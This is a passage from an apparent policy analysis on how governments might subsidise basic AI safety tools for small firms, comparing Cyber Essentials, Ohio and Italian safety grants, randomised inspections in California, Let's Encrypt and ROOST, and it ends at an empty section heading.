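The certificate has been compulsory since 2014 for certain central government contracts, mainly those involving personal information or some kinds of technology. In both evaluations, respondents most often gave this as their main reason for first getting certified (34% in 2023 and 35% in 2024). Holders in the second evaluation said a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required a certificate.

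Some private companies also require the certificate from their suppliers. Hewlett-Packard required it from about 600 small and medium suppliers in Britain. In DSIT's evaluation, 15% of certificate holders had made it mandatory for their suppliers, and another 33% were considering doing so.

Organisations also give a reason each time they apply, and CyberSmart's tables show how the answers have changed:

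| Main reason | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To give customers confidence | 10,219 (31%) | 18,301 (40%) |
| To improve security | 11,231 (34%) | 13,765 (30%) |
| Commercial contract | 4,161 (13%) | 5,736 (12%) |
| Government contract | 4,352 (13%) | 5,291 (11%) |

Firms that gave reassuring customers as their reason for certifying account for about 60% of the growth in certificates over these two years. CyberSmart classes this reason as voluntary, but a firm may give it because customers expect a certificate even when no contract requires one. Muncaster's article repeats a government statement that no organisation applied in the past year because a customer had asked. This is probably because the form no longer offers that answer, judging by CyberSmart's data.

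None of this evidence shows exactly how many certificates the contract rules caused, since a firm that names a government contract as its reason might have joined later anyway. Still, keeping a contract is a much stronger incentive than saving a few hundred pounds on a fee. The drawback of the contract rules is that a firm may want the certificate more than the security. Pye Tait found that the smallest firms were motivated more by customers and contracts, and less by their own security, than larger firms were.

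The government now wants large companies to apply more of this pressure. By November 2026, more than 230 organisations had signed its voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which DSIT (2026) described in a May newsletter. Signatories promise to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains, and the £7 million grant pays for certificates for suppliers they nominate. This combines a customer's demand with money and advice for the supplier. The results would be valuable evidence on subsidies for AI tools, but the grant is too new to have any.

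### AI-assisted attacks and a fixed list

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported in November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attackers' use of AI agents since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

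This supports the choice of controls. An AI agent that tries to break into a thousand firms in an hour still fails at those with the controls in place. NCSC's *Why 'building strong foundations' has never mattered more* (2026) likewise calls the fundamentals the best way to repel many common attacks. However, there appears to be no comparison of certified and uncertified firms since September, so this is the agency's judgment rather than a measured result.

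The scheme's timing is a bigger problem than its list of controls. Firms have 14 days to install important security updates, and AI can help an attacker exploit a weakness well before then. Some weaknesses have no update yet. In the Lancaster research, the controls only partly dealt with 40 vulnerabilities, and 38 of those needed a fix from the supplier. A certificate also describes a firm on the day of its assessment, and the next assessment may be a year away.

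CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice on advanced AI as reducing exposure, updating quickly, watching for malicious activity and responding when it appears. The five Cyber Essentials controls cover the first two but not the last two, so a firm can get a certificate without anyone watching for an intruder.

The NCSC and IASME review the requirements every year. The April 2026 version changed the assessment of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It also added rules under which firms can automatically fail for not installing updates, according to the security company DigitalXRAID.

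But every revision makes more work for firms, and difficulty keeping up with changes was the most common reason for leaving in the 2023 evaluation. A list of AI safety tools would probably need revising more often, because a provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. The travel agency might drop out if each revision meant new paperwork. A shared service that updated its own tests and filters would leave the agency with less to do.

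## Ohio's grants for workplace safety equipment

Nobody has compared the same firms' defences before and after they obtained Cyber Essentials, but Ohio has made that kind of comparison for physical safety equipment. The state's public insurer, the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers and pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages of those hurt at work. Since 1999 it has also helped pay for equipment that might prevent injuries.

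The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation's *Safety Intervention Grant Program* offers employers $3 for every $1 they contribute, up to $40,000, for equipment such as lift tables, conveyors and fall protection. If a warehouse buys $20,000 of lift tables so that staff don't have to bend down for heavy boxes, it pays $5,000 and the bureau pays $15,000. The maximum applies to each three-year cycle, according to Safety+Health's *Over $41M in workplace safety grants available to Ohio employers*.

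A grant goes through these steps:

1. The employer explains how the equipment would reduce injuries. A bureau consultant may visit the workplace and assess its safety.
2. If the bureau approves, the employer buys and installs the equipment.
3. The employer proves that it paid its share and spent all the money on the approved equipment.
4. The employer reports on the results for a year.

The Ohio Administrative Code's *Safety grant programs* lets the bureau recover misused grants and bars employers from cutting jobs because of the new equipment. It also rules out refunds for equipment an employer has already bought, but the bureau can still pay for equipment the employer was about to buy anyway. In the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *BWC Reopens Safety Grants With $41M Available* (2026), an association staff member recommended the money to manufacturers "already considering" a safety investment.

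So many employers wanted the safety grants that the bureau had to pause them in March 2026. It reopened them in August with more than $41 million for the fiscal year.

### Why an insurer pays for lift tables

The bureau pays for injuries, so it saves money when equipment prevents them. In the evaluation described below, claims cost the bureau roughly $230 a year for each full-time worker who would later use the equipment, or about $4,100 a year for a typical group of 18. This figure leaves out payments made more than about two and a half years after an injury. Final costs in Ohio have been about three times as high, so the full annual cost was probably closer to $12,400.

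The average grant was about $21,000. If the equipment halved the cost of claims, the bureau would save $6,200 a year and recover its money in a little over three years. If it cut the cost by a fifth, that would take more than eight years. (The employer may keep some of the saving through lower premiums.)

The bureau can wait for the savings from its grants, because private employers in Ohio have to buy this insurance from it unless they are allowed to insure themselves. A commercial insurer's policies last a year, so if it pays for a lift table and the employer then changes insurer, a competitor gets most of the savings. In 2014, the bureau's evaluators knew of no commercial insurer with a similar programme. They suggested that commercial insurers could require employers who leave early to repay the grant.

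This obstacle does not stop every insurer. Texas Mutual has to compete for its customers, and its grants are now on a list from CDC, the US public health agency.

### Two years before and two years after

*The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2014) covers 468 employers that installed equipment between 2003 and 2009. The researchers came from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research institute, and from the bureau, so the bureau helped to evaluate equipment it had paid for.

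Each employer identified the workers whom the equipment would affect. It then reported their hours and their injury claims for two years before the installation and two years after. The team analysed the number of claims with Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events that happen at random. In simplified form, the model is:

log(claims per hour worked) = a + b × year + c × after

- "Year" accounts for the long decline in claims, which would have continued without the grants.
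- "After" is 0 before the installation and 1 afterwards, so c measures the change that came with the equipment.

Claims were falling by 11% a year anyway, and the equipment was associated with a further 66% fall. A group with 10 claims a year would therefore expect about 7.9 a year two years later without the equipment, and 2.7 with it.

The team used a different model for costs because many groups had no claims. They first estimated the chance that a group would have no costs, and then the average cost among the rest.

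| Outcome for affected workers | Fall | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All claims, per hour worked | 66% | 42% to 81% |
| Claims that involved time off work | 78% | 61% to 88% |
| Cost of claims per full-time worker | 81% | 73% to 88% |
| Typical cost of one claim | 30% | 13% to 44% |

The claim rate fell by 80% at employers with fewer than 100 staff and by 53% at larger ones, though both estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap. The cost per worker fell by about the same amount in both groups.

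| Equipment | Employers | Claim rate | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and handling | 348 | down 69% | down 83% |
| Protection from accidents, such as machine guards | 38 | down 91% | down 89% |
| Equipment for several hazards | 69 | down 76% | down 88% |
| Ventilation | 8 | up 119% | up 253% |

The figures by type of equipment overstate the benefit because they include the decline that was happening anyway, about 22% over two years. The rise in claims after employers installed ventilation could easily be chance, since only eight employers did so. Bad air also tends to cause illnesses that take years to appear, so two years of claims would not show the benefit even if the ventilation worked.

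### Regression to the mean

After an unusually bad year, an employer's claims are likely to fall even if nobody does anything, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose an employer averages 10 claims a year, has 16 in a bad year and applies for a grant. If claims return to 10 the next year, they will have fallen by 37.5%, although the equipment may have done nothing.

Using two years of data before the grant reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the employer had 10 claims in the first year and 16 in the second, the average is 13, and a return to 10 still looks like a fall of 23%.

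The programme's rules made this more likely. For most of the period, an employer could get a grant only if it had already had at least one claim that the equipment could have prevented. If many small groups of workers each average one such claim every two years, about 37% of them will have none in a given two years by chance, and those groups can't apply. The rest will average 1.58 claims. When they go back to averaging one, their claims will appear to have fallen by 37%.

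For a group that averages five claims in two years, the same rule produces a false fall of less than 1%. The rule may therefore explain part of the gap between small and large employers, and the 80% figure for small employers deserves particular caution.

Wurzelbacher and colleagues looked for signs of regression to the mean. If employers had applied after a sudden bad year, claims should have jumped just before the grant, but the rate rose only 3% from the first pre-grant year to the second. Regression to the mean should also produce a single drop, but the rate kept falling, to 50% of its starting level in the first year after installation and 31% in the second.

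These checks are reassuring but not conclusive, because both years before the grant could have been unusually bad and the team had no earlier data on the affected workers. The team did have earlier data on each employer's whole workforce, and there costs rose before the grant and then dropped sharply. The team accepted that regression to the mean may explain part of the fall but concluded that the equipment still had a substantial effect.

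### What else could explain the fall

Employers decided which claims belonged to the affected workers. An employer that wanted its grant to look successful could have attributed some of those workers' injuries to other staff. If many had done so, claims among the other staff should have risen noticeably. They rose by 6%, which could easily be due to chance. This check would not detect unreported injuries.

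The study's totals imply that the affected workers' hours more than doubled after the grants of 2004 and 2005, which is harder to explain. Claims at those employers fell by 55%, but claims per hour fell by about 80%. The groups of workers may have grown, or some employers may have counted more people's hours after the grant than before it, which would exaggerate the improvement. For grants from 2006 to 2009, hours hardly changed and claims still fell by two thirds, from 967 to 319, before adjusting for the general decline. So the increase in hours probably doesn't account for most of the result.

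The study also can't separate the effect of the equipment from the effects of everything else that came with it. A consultant examined the workplace, reviewed five years of claims and could recommend other improvements. Managers then had to report on the same group of workers every three months. Wurzelbacher and colleagues thought this extra attention might have helped, since claims fell after employers got very different kinds of equipment.

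The biggest weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The model estimates the general decline from the participants themselves, who installed their equipment in different years. This avoids comparing careful employers with careless ones, but it can't show what the participants would have done without a grant, and some might have bought the lift tables anyway. Bureau staff thought that participants were more committed to safety than most employers, so the results may not apply to others.

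### Italy's race to click

Italy's safety grants provide a better comparison group. Its national workplace insurer, INAIL, has awarded about €3 billion since 2010 for safety investments that go beyond legal requirements. Firms with eligible projects log in on a set "click day", and INAIL funds the fastest until the money runs out, which can happen within seconds. About one applicant in five succeeds. The slower applicants form a natural comparison group because they wanted the same grant.

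*È possibile incentivare la sicurezza sui luoghi di lavoro?* (Castaldo, Ragazzi and Sella, 2023), a collection of studies on the programme, includes an analysis of the 2013 equipment grants, which covered up to 65% of a project's cost, to a maximum of €130,000. Between 2015 and 2019, funded companies had 240 fewer injuries a year per 100,000 employees than similar applicants that had clicked too late, a fall of roughly 15% from the model's estimated starting rate of around 1,650. The analysts found no difference between the two groups' trends in 2011 and 2012, before anyone had received the money.

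The click day only partly resembles a lottery. Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella report in *Risk management systems for occupational safety and health* that between 29% and 51% of the firms selected each year never received the money, because they withdrew or failed a check. The firms that completed the process may have been better organised. To account for this, the analysts chose late applicants that resembled the funded firms on paper, but they could not match them on unrecorded qualities. Some late applicants also probably made the investment with their own money, which would bias the results in the other direction by making the grants look less effective.

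INAIL also pays for consultants and certificates when a firm sets up a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. The evidence for these grants is weaker. In *Evaluating incentives for investments to enhance occupational safety and health*, Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella (2025) studied about 7,800 workplaces. Their first comparison gave unstable results. A later model found about 27% fewer severe accidents per employee in funded workplaces, but no fall in the number of severe accidents. The rate may have been lower because funded firms hired more people. The researchers had not yet checked whether some firms wanted the certificate mainly to win public contracts, as some British firms want Cyber Essentials.

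### Random inspections in California

The strongest study in this field is about inspections, not subsidies. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The inspected firms showed no sign of losing jobs or sales, or of being more likely to close.

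Random assignment keeps regression to the mean from biasing the comparison, because a firm coming off a bad year is as likely to be in one group as in the other. It also removes the bias from comparing firms that volunteer with firms that don't.

Ohio's 66% is much larger than these results, but it covers only the workers who used the new equipment. At a typical small employer, these workers made up 35% of the staff but accounted for only about 24 of every 100 claims, because their colleagues' claim rate was about 70% higher. A 66% fall among them would prevent about 16 of those 100 claims. At a typical large employer, where they made up 15% of the staff, it would prevent about 6 of every 100.

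| Programme | Comparison | Fall in injuries across the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, equipment grants | Same workers before and after | About 16% (small employers) or 6% (large) |
| Italy, equipment grants | Applicants that clicked too late | About 15% |
| California, inspections | Firms not chosen at random | 9.4% |

On this measure, Ohio's result is no longer surprising. Some of it may still be regression to the mean, but the Italian study makes it more plausible that paying for equipment prevents injuries. The Californian study suggests that an inspection can have a similar effect without a grant. However, it measured the effect on firms that inspectors visited, not on firms that only feared a visit, and it doesn't show whether a grant and an inspection work better together.

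### From lift tables to chatbots

An injury at work usually leaves a record with a date, a cost and the name of an employer, but a customer who gets the wrong refund date from the travel agency's chatbot may lose the money and never complain. A programme that counted complaints might appear to do harm, because a firm that installs monitoring software will notice more of its mistakes.

Serious AI accidents are also probably too rare for Ohio's method. If one small firm in 1,000 had a serious chatbot accident each year, a group of 468 firms would have about one every two years. Even if a tool prevented all of them, a study of that size would not detect the difference. Evaluators would have to measure something more frequent, such as the share of wrong answers in a repeated test. That would be a reasonable measure of everyday errors, but evaluators could learn little from it about rare disasters.

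Ohio's ventilation grants show the risk of judging subsidies by short-term results. An insurer that looked only at two years of claims would stop paying for ventilation and buy more lift tables. A government that judged AI tools by quick, countable results would likewise favour filters for abusive messages over work on slower or less visible harms.

Insurers could pay for some AI safety tools, but only where they would otherwise pay for the damage. Workers' compensation is compulsory in Ohio and covers the people who get hurt. An insurer that covered the dental practice against patients' claims might pay for a test of the practice's chatbot, but it would have no financial reason to prevent harm to strangers who will never trace it to the practice. Insurers would therefore contribute least to preventing the uncompensated losses that are the main reason for a public subsidy.

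The equipment also differs, because a lift table works without anyone's attention, whereas an AI guardrail needs someone to set its threshold and read its alarms. The travel agency's closest equivalent to a lift table is the stricter booking look-up, which protects every customer without further effort. Ohio's results are more relevant to built-in changes like this than to guidance or written procedures, for which the Italian evidence is weaker.

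Much of Ohio's administrative process would transfer easily to subsidies for AI safety tools. Whatever matching rate it chose, a government could approve a tool before the firm buys it, ask for proof of payment and require a report a year later. It could also send an adviser, as the British programme for charities and small AI companies did. Ohio's study can't show how much of the improvement came from the consultant, but a firm that has never tested a chatbot probably needs advice more than a warehouse buying a lift table does.

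Ohio has since shortened the reporting period for its grants, which makes their results harder to study. Employers in the evaluation reported for two years after installation, but XACC's *Safety Intervention Grant Available*, a notice on a chamber of commerce website, lists a cut to one year among several changes that make the grants easier to get. The cut means less work for employers, but one year of reports would have missed the second year of the evaluation, when claims fell furthest.

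An AI programme could get better evidence than Ohio's at little extra cost. When the money runs short, as it did in Ohio in March 2026, the government has to turn some eligible firms away. If it chose them by lottery, they would be a fair comparison group for the firms it funded.

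## Free tools paid for by companies and charities: Let's Encrypt and ROOST

Public insurers paid for the safety equipment in Ohio and Italy, but companies and charities have provided most of the money for two other sets of free safety tools, Let's Encrypt and ROOST. Let's Encrypt gives websites the certificates they need for encryption. ROOST, the non-profit mentioned earlier, gives online platforms software to deal with harmful content. Let's Encrypt covers hundreds of millions of websites, far more than the number of firms that hold Cyber Essentials, and researchers have studied why it spread. ROOST is much younger, but its software is closer to a basic set of AI safety tools.

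### What a web certificate does

When a customer types a card number into the travel agency's website, the number passes through other people's equipment, such as a café's wireless network. If the site is unencrypted, whoever controls that equipment can read the number or alter the page. HTTPS, the encrypted way of loading web pages, prevents both. It requires a certificate, a digital file confirming that an encryption key belongs to that website. Certificate authorities, which are organisations that browsers trust, issue these certificates. Without one, a browser could set up an encrypted connection to an impostor.

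The site's owner pays for the certificate, but much of the benefit goes to visitors, which is another externality. In mid-2015, the five largest authorities selling certificates charged an average of $178 a year for a single site, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), the founders' account of the project. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study that the founders cite found that only 45% of certificates were set up correctly, and about 20% expired before anyone renewed them.

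### Issuing certificates without people

People from the browser maker Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, a digital rights group) and the University of Michigan set up the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) in 2013 to run Let's Encrypt. It opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the website's server does the work that an administrator used to do:

1. The program registers with Let's Encrypt and asks for a certificate for the site's address.
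2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code.
3. The program puts the code in a file at an agreed place on the website.
4. Let's Encrypt looks for the file. If the code is there, the program evidently controls the site.
5. The program sends the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.
6. Before the certificate expires, the program repeats the process.

Some programs, such as EFF's Certbot, also install the certificate and correct the server's settings. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people want to renew by hand every quarter. The standard period will fall to 45 days in 2028.

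Automation makes each certificate extremely cheap. ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, and the following January its certificates covered 155 million domain names, so each name cost about two cents a year. (This leaves out services that companies donated.)

The certificates also worked in existing browsers from the start, because an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for them. An earlier free scheme, DANE, needed browsers to change first. No major browser did, so hardly any websites adopted it.

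### How far encryption spread

The figures below come from Aas and colleagues, ISRG's annual reports (2019, 2025), and Willison (2025), a blog that cites Let's Encrypt's own statistics.

| Date | Let's Encrypt | Encrypted page loads worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 1 million certificates issued by March | 39% |
| 2019 | 155 million domain names covered in January | Over 80% |
| Late 2025 | 762 million websites | About 80% (Firefox) |

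Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (November 2026) put the total at over 750 million websites.

Let's Encrypt's own certificates cannot account for most of the doubling in encrypted page loads that people often credit to it. In September 2019, only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox relied on them. Connections and page loads are different measures, but 3.7% is too small for the difference to matter much. Most browsing goes to a small number of big websites, which mostly used other certificate authorities. This also explains why the encrypted share of page loads barely changed after 2019 while the number of sites using Let's Encrypt grew about fivefold.

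The share of page loads that are encrypted is an unreliable measure of HTTPS adoption because it depends on how people browse. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two people who search Google, which is encrypted, and open the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so Google loads once and 10% of the page loads are encrypted. The other presses "back" between results, so Google loads nine times and 50% are encrypted.

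Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 consistently popular websites. Between September 2015 and January 2019, the number without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362, a drop of 41,780. Only 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt at the end, so at least 11,500 newly encrypted sites used another certificate authority. The true number is probably much higher, because in a related count of long-popular sites using Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously had a certificate from another authority. For those sites, the free certificate replaced an existing one, which is the crowding out that economists worry about.

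Small sites benefited more than large ones. Let's Encrypt served 5% of the encrypted sites among the 1,000 most popular, 35% of those among the top million, and 58% of all domain names with working encryption. A subsidy for AI safety tools would have much the same aim of helping smaller organizations, since large companies can already pay for their own tools.

### Price, automation and default settings

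Free certificates alone were not enough to make encryption widespread. Another authority, StartCom, offered them for non-commercial sites from 2011, yet more than half of page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. StartCom is an imperfect test because it excluded businesses and charged for cancelling a certificate, but its customers also still had to install certificates themselves.

Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt's zero price and its automation depended on each other. A certificate authority that paid staff to check every request could not have given away millions of certificates. Automation works poorly if someone has to pay, since an expired credit card can stop a renewal. A hosting company, which runs websites for its customers, would also have hesitated to order certificates for all those sites at $178 each.

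Once certificates were free and automatic, about 200 hosting companies built them into their services. The effect shows up in who requested certificates in December 2018 and January 2019:

| Program | Share of computers requesting certificates | Share of domain names covered |
|---|---|---|
| Certbot, which the server's operator installs | 50% | 11% |
| cPanel, a control panel common at hosting companies | 3% | 49% |

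Half the computers belonged to people who had made an effort to set up encryption, but those computers covered only a ninth of the domain names. On the website builder Wix, every customer got encryption without needing to know what a certificate was. Let's Encrypt first issued a million certificates in a day in September 2018, and ISRG gives much of the credit to Squarespace and Shopify, which had built the service into their products. But defaults explain only part of Let's Encrypt's coverage, since the largest companies that gave certificates to all their customers accounted for only 34% of the names it covered.

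*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) examined which factors were associated with encryption among the million most popular websites in August 2017. About 60% of the top 10,000 sites used encryption, compared with 45% of the rest. A site's age and server software had little association with whether it was encrypted. The cost of a certificate and whether the hosting company provided one automatically did matter, particularly for less popular sites.

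Selection could explain part of these correlations, because an owner who cares about security may choose a host that offers encryption. This is less of a problem where a host turned on encryption for existing customers.

### Warnings and search rankings

Website owners also came under pressure from browsers. In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began to warn people who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page, which Threatpost described as another contributor to adoption. The warnings may well explain some of the later growth. But Felt and colleagues found that the encrypted share of desktop browsing had already risen by more than ten percentage points during 2016, and the warnings could explain that rise only if owners acted in advance.

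Google also ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, though it called this a very lightweight signal. The US government required encryption on federal websites, which are a tiny part of the web. After revelations about surveillance, many large companies encrypted their sites for reasons mostly unrelated to the price of a certificate.

None of these studies can show how many percentage points each cause contributed, because the changes overlapped and reached most of the web together. Let's Encrypt may also have made the warnings possible, since browser makers could more easily criticise unencrypted sites once encryption was free. A better study would compare hosting companies that switched encryption on by default at different times. If adoption jumped at each company when it made the switch, the default would be the likely cause.

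In AI, the closest equivalent to a hosting company is the firm that sells the travel agency its chatbot. That firm could switch on logging for every customer and run a standard test before each update, without the agency having to decide anything. A guardrail would be harder to switch on without customers noticing, because it blocks some legitimate messages and each customer needs its own threshold.

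### ROOST

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, launched in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reported $27 million in funding, while François's *Launching ROOST* put it at $28 million. The founding partners include four technology companies (Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox) and several philanthropies, such as the Knight Foundation.

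The chat platform Discord had a reason of its own to join ROOST. It used to rent software that scanned content for spam and abuse from a start-up called Smyte. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord then had to build its own system, much like those other platforms had already built. Engineers told ROOST's head of product that they had rebuilt the same tools at one employer after another.

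ROOST gives away three kinds of tools:

- Osprey, which Discord donated, looks for patterns of behaviour, such as a group of accounts working together, and helps staff investigate them.
- Coop, which ROOST acquired from a company called Cove, manages the work of human reviewers and carries out their decisions.
- The ROOST Model Community shares AI models that classify content. ROOST also helped OpenAI release gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that judges text against a firm's own written rules.

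ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announced the first full version of Coop in June 2026. This version is easier to install than February's trial version, and staff can now change settings on screen that used to require direct database access. Coop and Osprey did not yet work together, but ROOST was building a connection between them.

### One small platform

Kyodo is a messaging platform for online communities whose users have sent more than 150 million messages. If a detection tool flags a photograph in a Kyodo chat, Coop sends it to a suitable reviewer and shows the information needed for a decision. Coop then records the decision and applies it, for example by removing the photograph. If the image shows child sexual abuse, Coop can send a report directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports.

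ROOST reports that Coop helped Kyodo catch threats that had previously gone undetected. Kyodo's chief executive says the tool transformed how the company protects people, especially children, and praises ROOST's support. This is a testimonial, with no count of threats caught before and after Kyodo adopted Coop. Coop mainly organises reviews, so some of the improvement may have come from the detection tools that connect to it.

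Kyodo still needs human reviewers. If its filters flagged one message in 10,000 (an invented rate), 150 million messages would produce 15,000 to check. At a minute each, that is 250 hours of work, some of it with deeply upsetting material.

Another organisation, which has tens of millions of users, estimates that running Coop itself cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. The saving does not appear to include reviewers' wages. This shows that a free tool can replace an expensive one, but not that anyone became safer, since the organisation was already paying for such tools. If Kyodo's account is right, its case is the better example of additional safety.

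ROOST does not appear to have published how many organisations use Coop or Osprey, so outsiders cannot yet compare its reach with that of Let's Encrypt. Its reach will probably stay much smaller, because Coop is for platforms where people post things for others to see, and a business like the dental practice has no use for it. A firm that needs Coop has to run it on its own servers. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, warned that small developers and non-profits may lack the skills to adapt such tools, and suggested training, grants or dedicated technical help.

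Surman and Bdeir write in *ROOST* that ROOST does offer hands-on help from technical experts. The total cost of that help rises with every firm that needs it, unlike the cost of copying Coop.

### The yearly cost of free software

Let's Encrypt's first certificate was only the start of the expense. In January 2022, an error in its checks forced it to revoke about two million certificates. Its engineers then developed a way to tell websites to renew early, so that a similar mistake would not take them offline. By 2025, ISRG listed 25 staff, including four who raise money, and about 12% of its spending went on fundraising. (It also runs other projects, and Let's Encrypt accounts for about half of its spending.)

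Costs can also rise without warning. In early December 2026, news broke of problems with encryption algorithms that will require urgent changes across the industry. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes the work to prepare software such as Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains. Linuxiac's *Let's Encrypt Plans Post-Quantum Certificates for Early 2027* (2026) reported that certificates designed to withstand quantum computers should arrive in February. The owner of a small site whose certificates renew automatically may have little to do, but only because someone else is paying engineers to do the work.

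Free software that too few people maintain can put all its users at risk. Khan gives the example of log4j, a widely used free component with a small group of developers, which turned out to have a serious security flaw. A free AI guardrail would need at least as much upkeep, because people keep finding new ways around guardrails and providers keep changing the models they protect.

### Would public money have helped?

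Let's Encrypt is evidence that a public good can be supplied by someone other than a government. Its early funders were Mozilla, EFF and the technology companies Cisco and Akamai. If a government had offered to cover the full cost in 2014, these funders might have kept their money, and the public would have paid for something it was about to get free. US National Science Foundation grants did play a small part by supporting the research in the founders' paper.

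However, donors can stop giving. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of ISRG's income in 2018. By 2025, sponsorship provided 40%, grants 24% and other contributions 23%. ROOST's $27 million would last nine years if it spent $3 million a year, as ISRG did in 2018, but less than three years if it spent $10 million a year.

Donors also choose which tools to fund. Discord, Roblox and Google have to deal with abusive content, so they gain from better shared tools for handling it. Even here, François (2025) acknowledged in *ROOST in Review* that some of the most urgently needed free components, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. No large company has an obvious reason to pay for a set of test questions about travel refunds, so the case for public money is stronger for tools like that than for those big platforms already want.

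Governments can also pay for a tool's upkeep without taking it over. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds free software, is giving Let's Encrypt more than €1 million through 2027 for a new kind of certificate. Signatures that resist quantum computers are so large that they could slow connections or make them fail. The new certificates avoid this by sharing one signature across a batch. Let's Encrypt (2026) calls the contract its largest single investment in preparing for quantum computers.

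According to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, the agency's fund had put over €23.5 million into more than 60 technologies by late 2024. That is an average of at most about €390,000 each, which is little for software that millions of people use. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) calls for a similar fund for the whole European Union and blames chronic under-investment in maintenance for security risks. The letter is advocacy, but the work that followed December's encryption news is an example of the problem it describes.

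### Who sets the standard

A company that donates a tool can influence what other firms consider normal safety practice. If Discord's software sorts abuse in a certain way, a small platform that adopts the software will probably do the same, and a regulator may come to expect that approach. ROOST's donors are in a good position to have this influence. Discord supplied Osprey, OpenAI supplied gpt-oss-safeguard, and François announced at the launch that Roblox would co-chair the technical advisory committee.

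ROOST answers that it is a non-profit, not a membership organisation for companies, and that the people who use its tools should govern them. It has a Technical Design Committee with members from across the field, and anyone can attend its working group meetings. It also lets each platform set its own content rules, so Kyodo can use Coop to enforce rules that Discord would reject.

The strongest part of this answer is that anyone may copy and change the software. Twitter could cut off Smyte's customers because it controlled the service they depended on, but nobody can cut off a platform that runs Coop on its own servers. Still, a small firm can rarely afford to maintain its own version, so in practice it will accept most of what ROOST decides. Committees and open meetings help only if small firms have time to take part.

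Let's Encrypt's founders reduced this problem by giving their method to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, so that other certificate authorities could use it. Their task was easier than ROOST's, because whether a program controls a website is a factual question, whereas platforms disagree about what counts as harassment. ROOST is still far from setting a standard for everyone. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not on its list of partners at the launch.

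## How a subsidy could be designed and what it would cost

From January 2022 to February 2023, Britain's Help to Grow: Digital scheme offered small firms vouchers for half the price of a year of approved business software, up to £5,000. The government had hoped to reach 100,000 firms in about three and a half years, but according to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023), firms redeemed 830 vouchers before the scheme closed early. The software was for accounting, online sales and customer records, but vouchers for AI safety tools would involve the same decisions.

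### Who is eligible

Free shared software hardly needs an eligibility rule, because each extra user costs almost nothing. Vouchers do need one, since every voucher costs money.

A limit on company size is easy to check and keeps the money away from companies that can pay for the tools themselves. But a limit can exclude the firms that most want help. Help to Grow at first turned away firms with fewer than five employees. It admitted them in July 2022, and they made 46% of all applications.

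Eligibility could also depend on how a firm uses AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and that only the screening may need an independent evaluation. Basing eligibility on use would direct money to the riskier uses, but somebody would have to judge each case. A short list of qualifying uses, such as chatbots that talk to customers and agents that can spend money, would save time. IMDA also requires AI applications in its Sandbox to be live or about to go live, which rules out experiments.

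A government could limit vouchers to firms that are new to the tool, so that it doesn't pay for what firms already do. Help to Grow had such a rule, with an exception for major upgrades, but some firms already using a free version of a product had trouble getting the discount on the paid version. A similar rule for AI might exclude the travel agency because its chatbot came with a basic filter. It would be safer to exclude only firms that have already paid for an outside test.

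### What counts as a basic tool

The government can either approve particular products or specify what a tool must do. A list of approved products is simpler for firms that can't judge quality, and it makes fraud harder. But Help to Grow's list covered only three types of software and lacked some of the best-known brands. An official told the evaluators that firms visited the website, noticed the missing brands and left.

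Describing what a tool must do avoids this problem. The rule might say that a guardrail must check both messages and replies, let the firm set the threshold, and come with error rates from a public test. Any product that met these requirements would qualify, but a weak product might meet them too, so the government would still have to test a sample.

The definition should also cover setting up a tool. In a follow-up survey of Help to Grow applicants, 48% said they needed extra support to integrate their software. The scheme was due to offer one-to-one advice but closed before the advice began. For an AI guardrail, eligible costs could include a day of a specialist's time to label a sample of messages and choose the threshold.

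### Who updates the list

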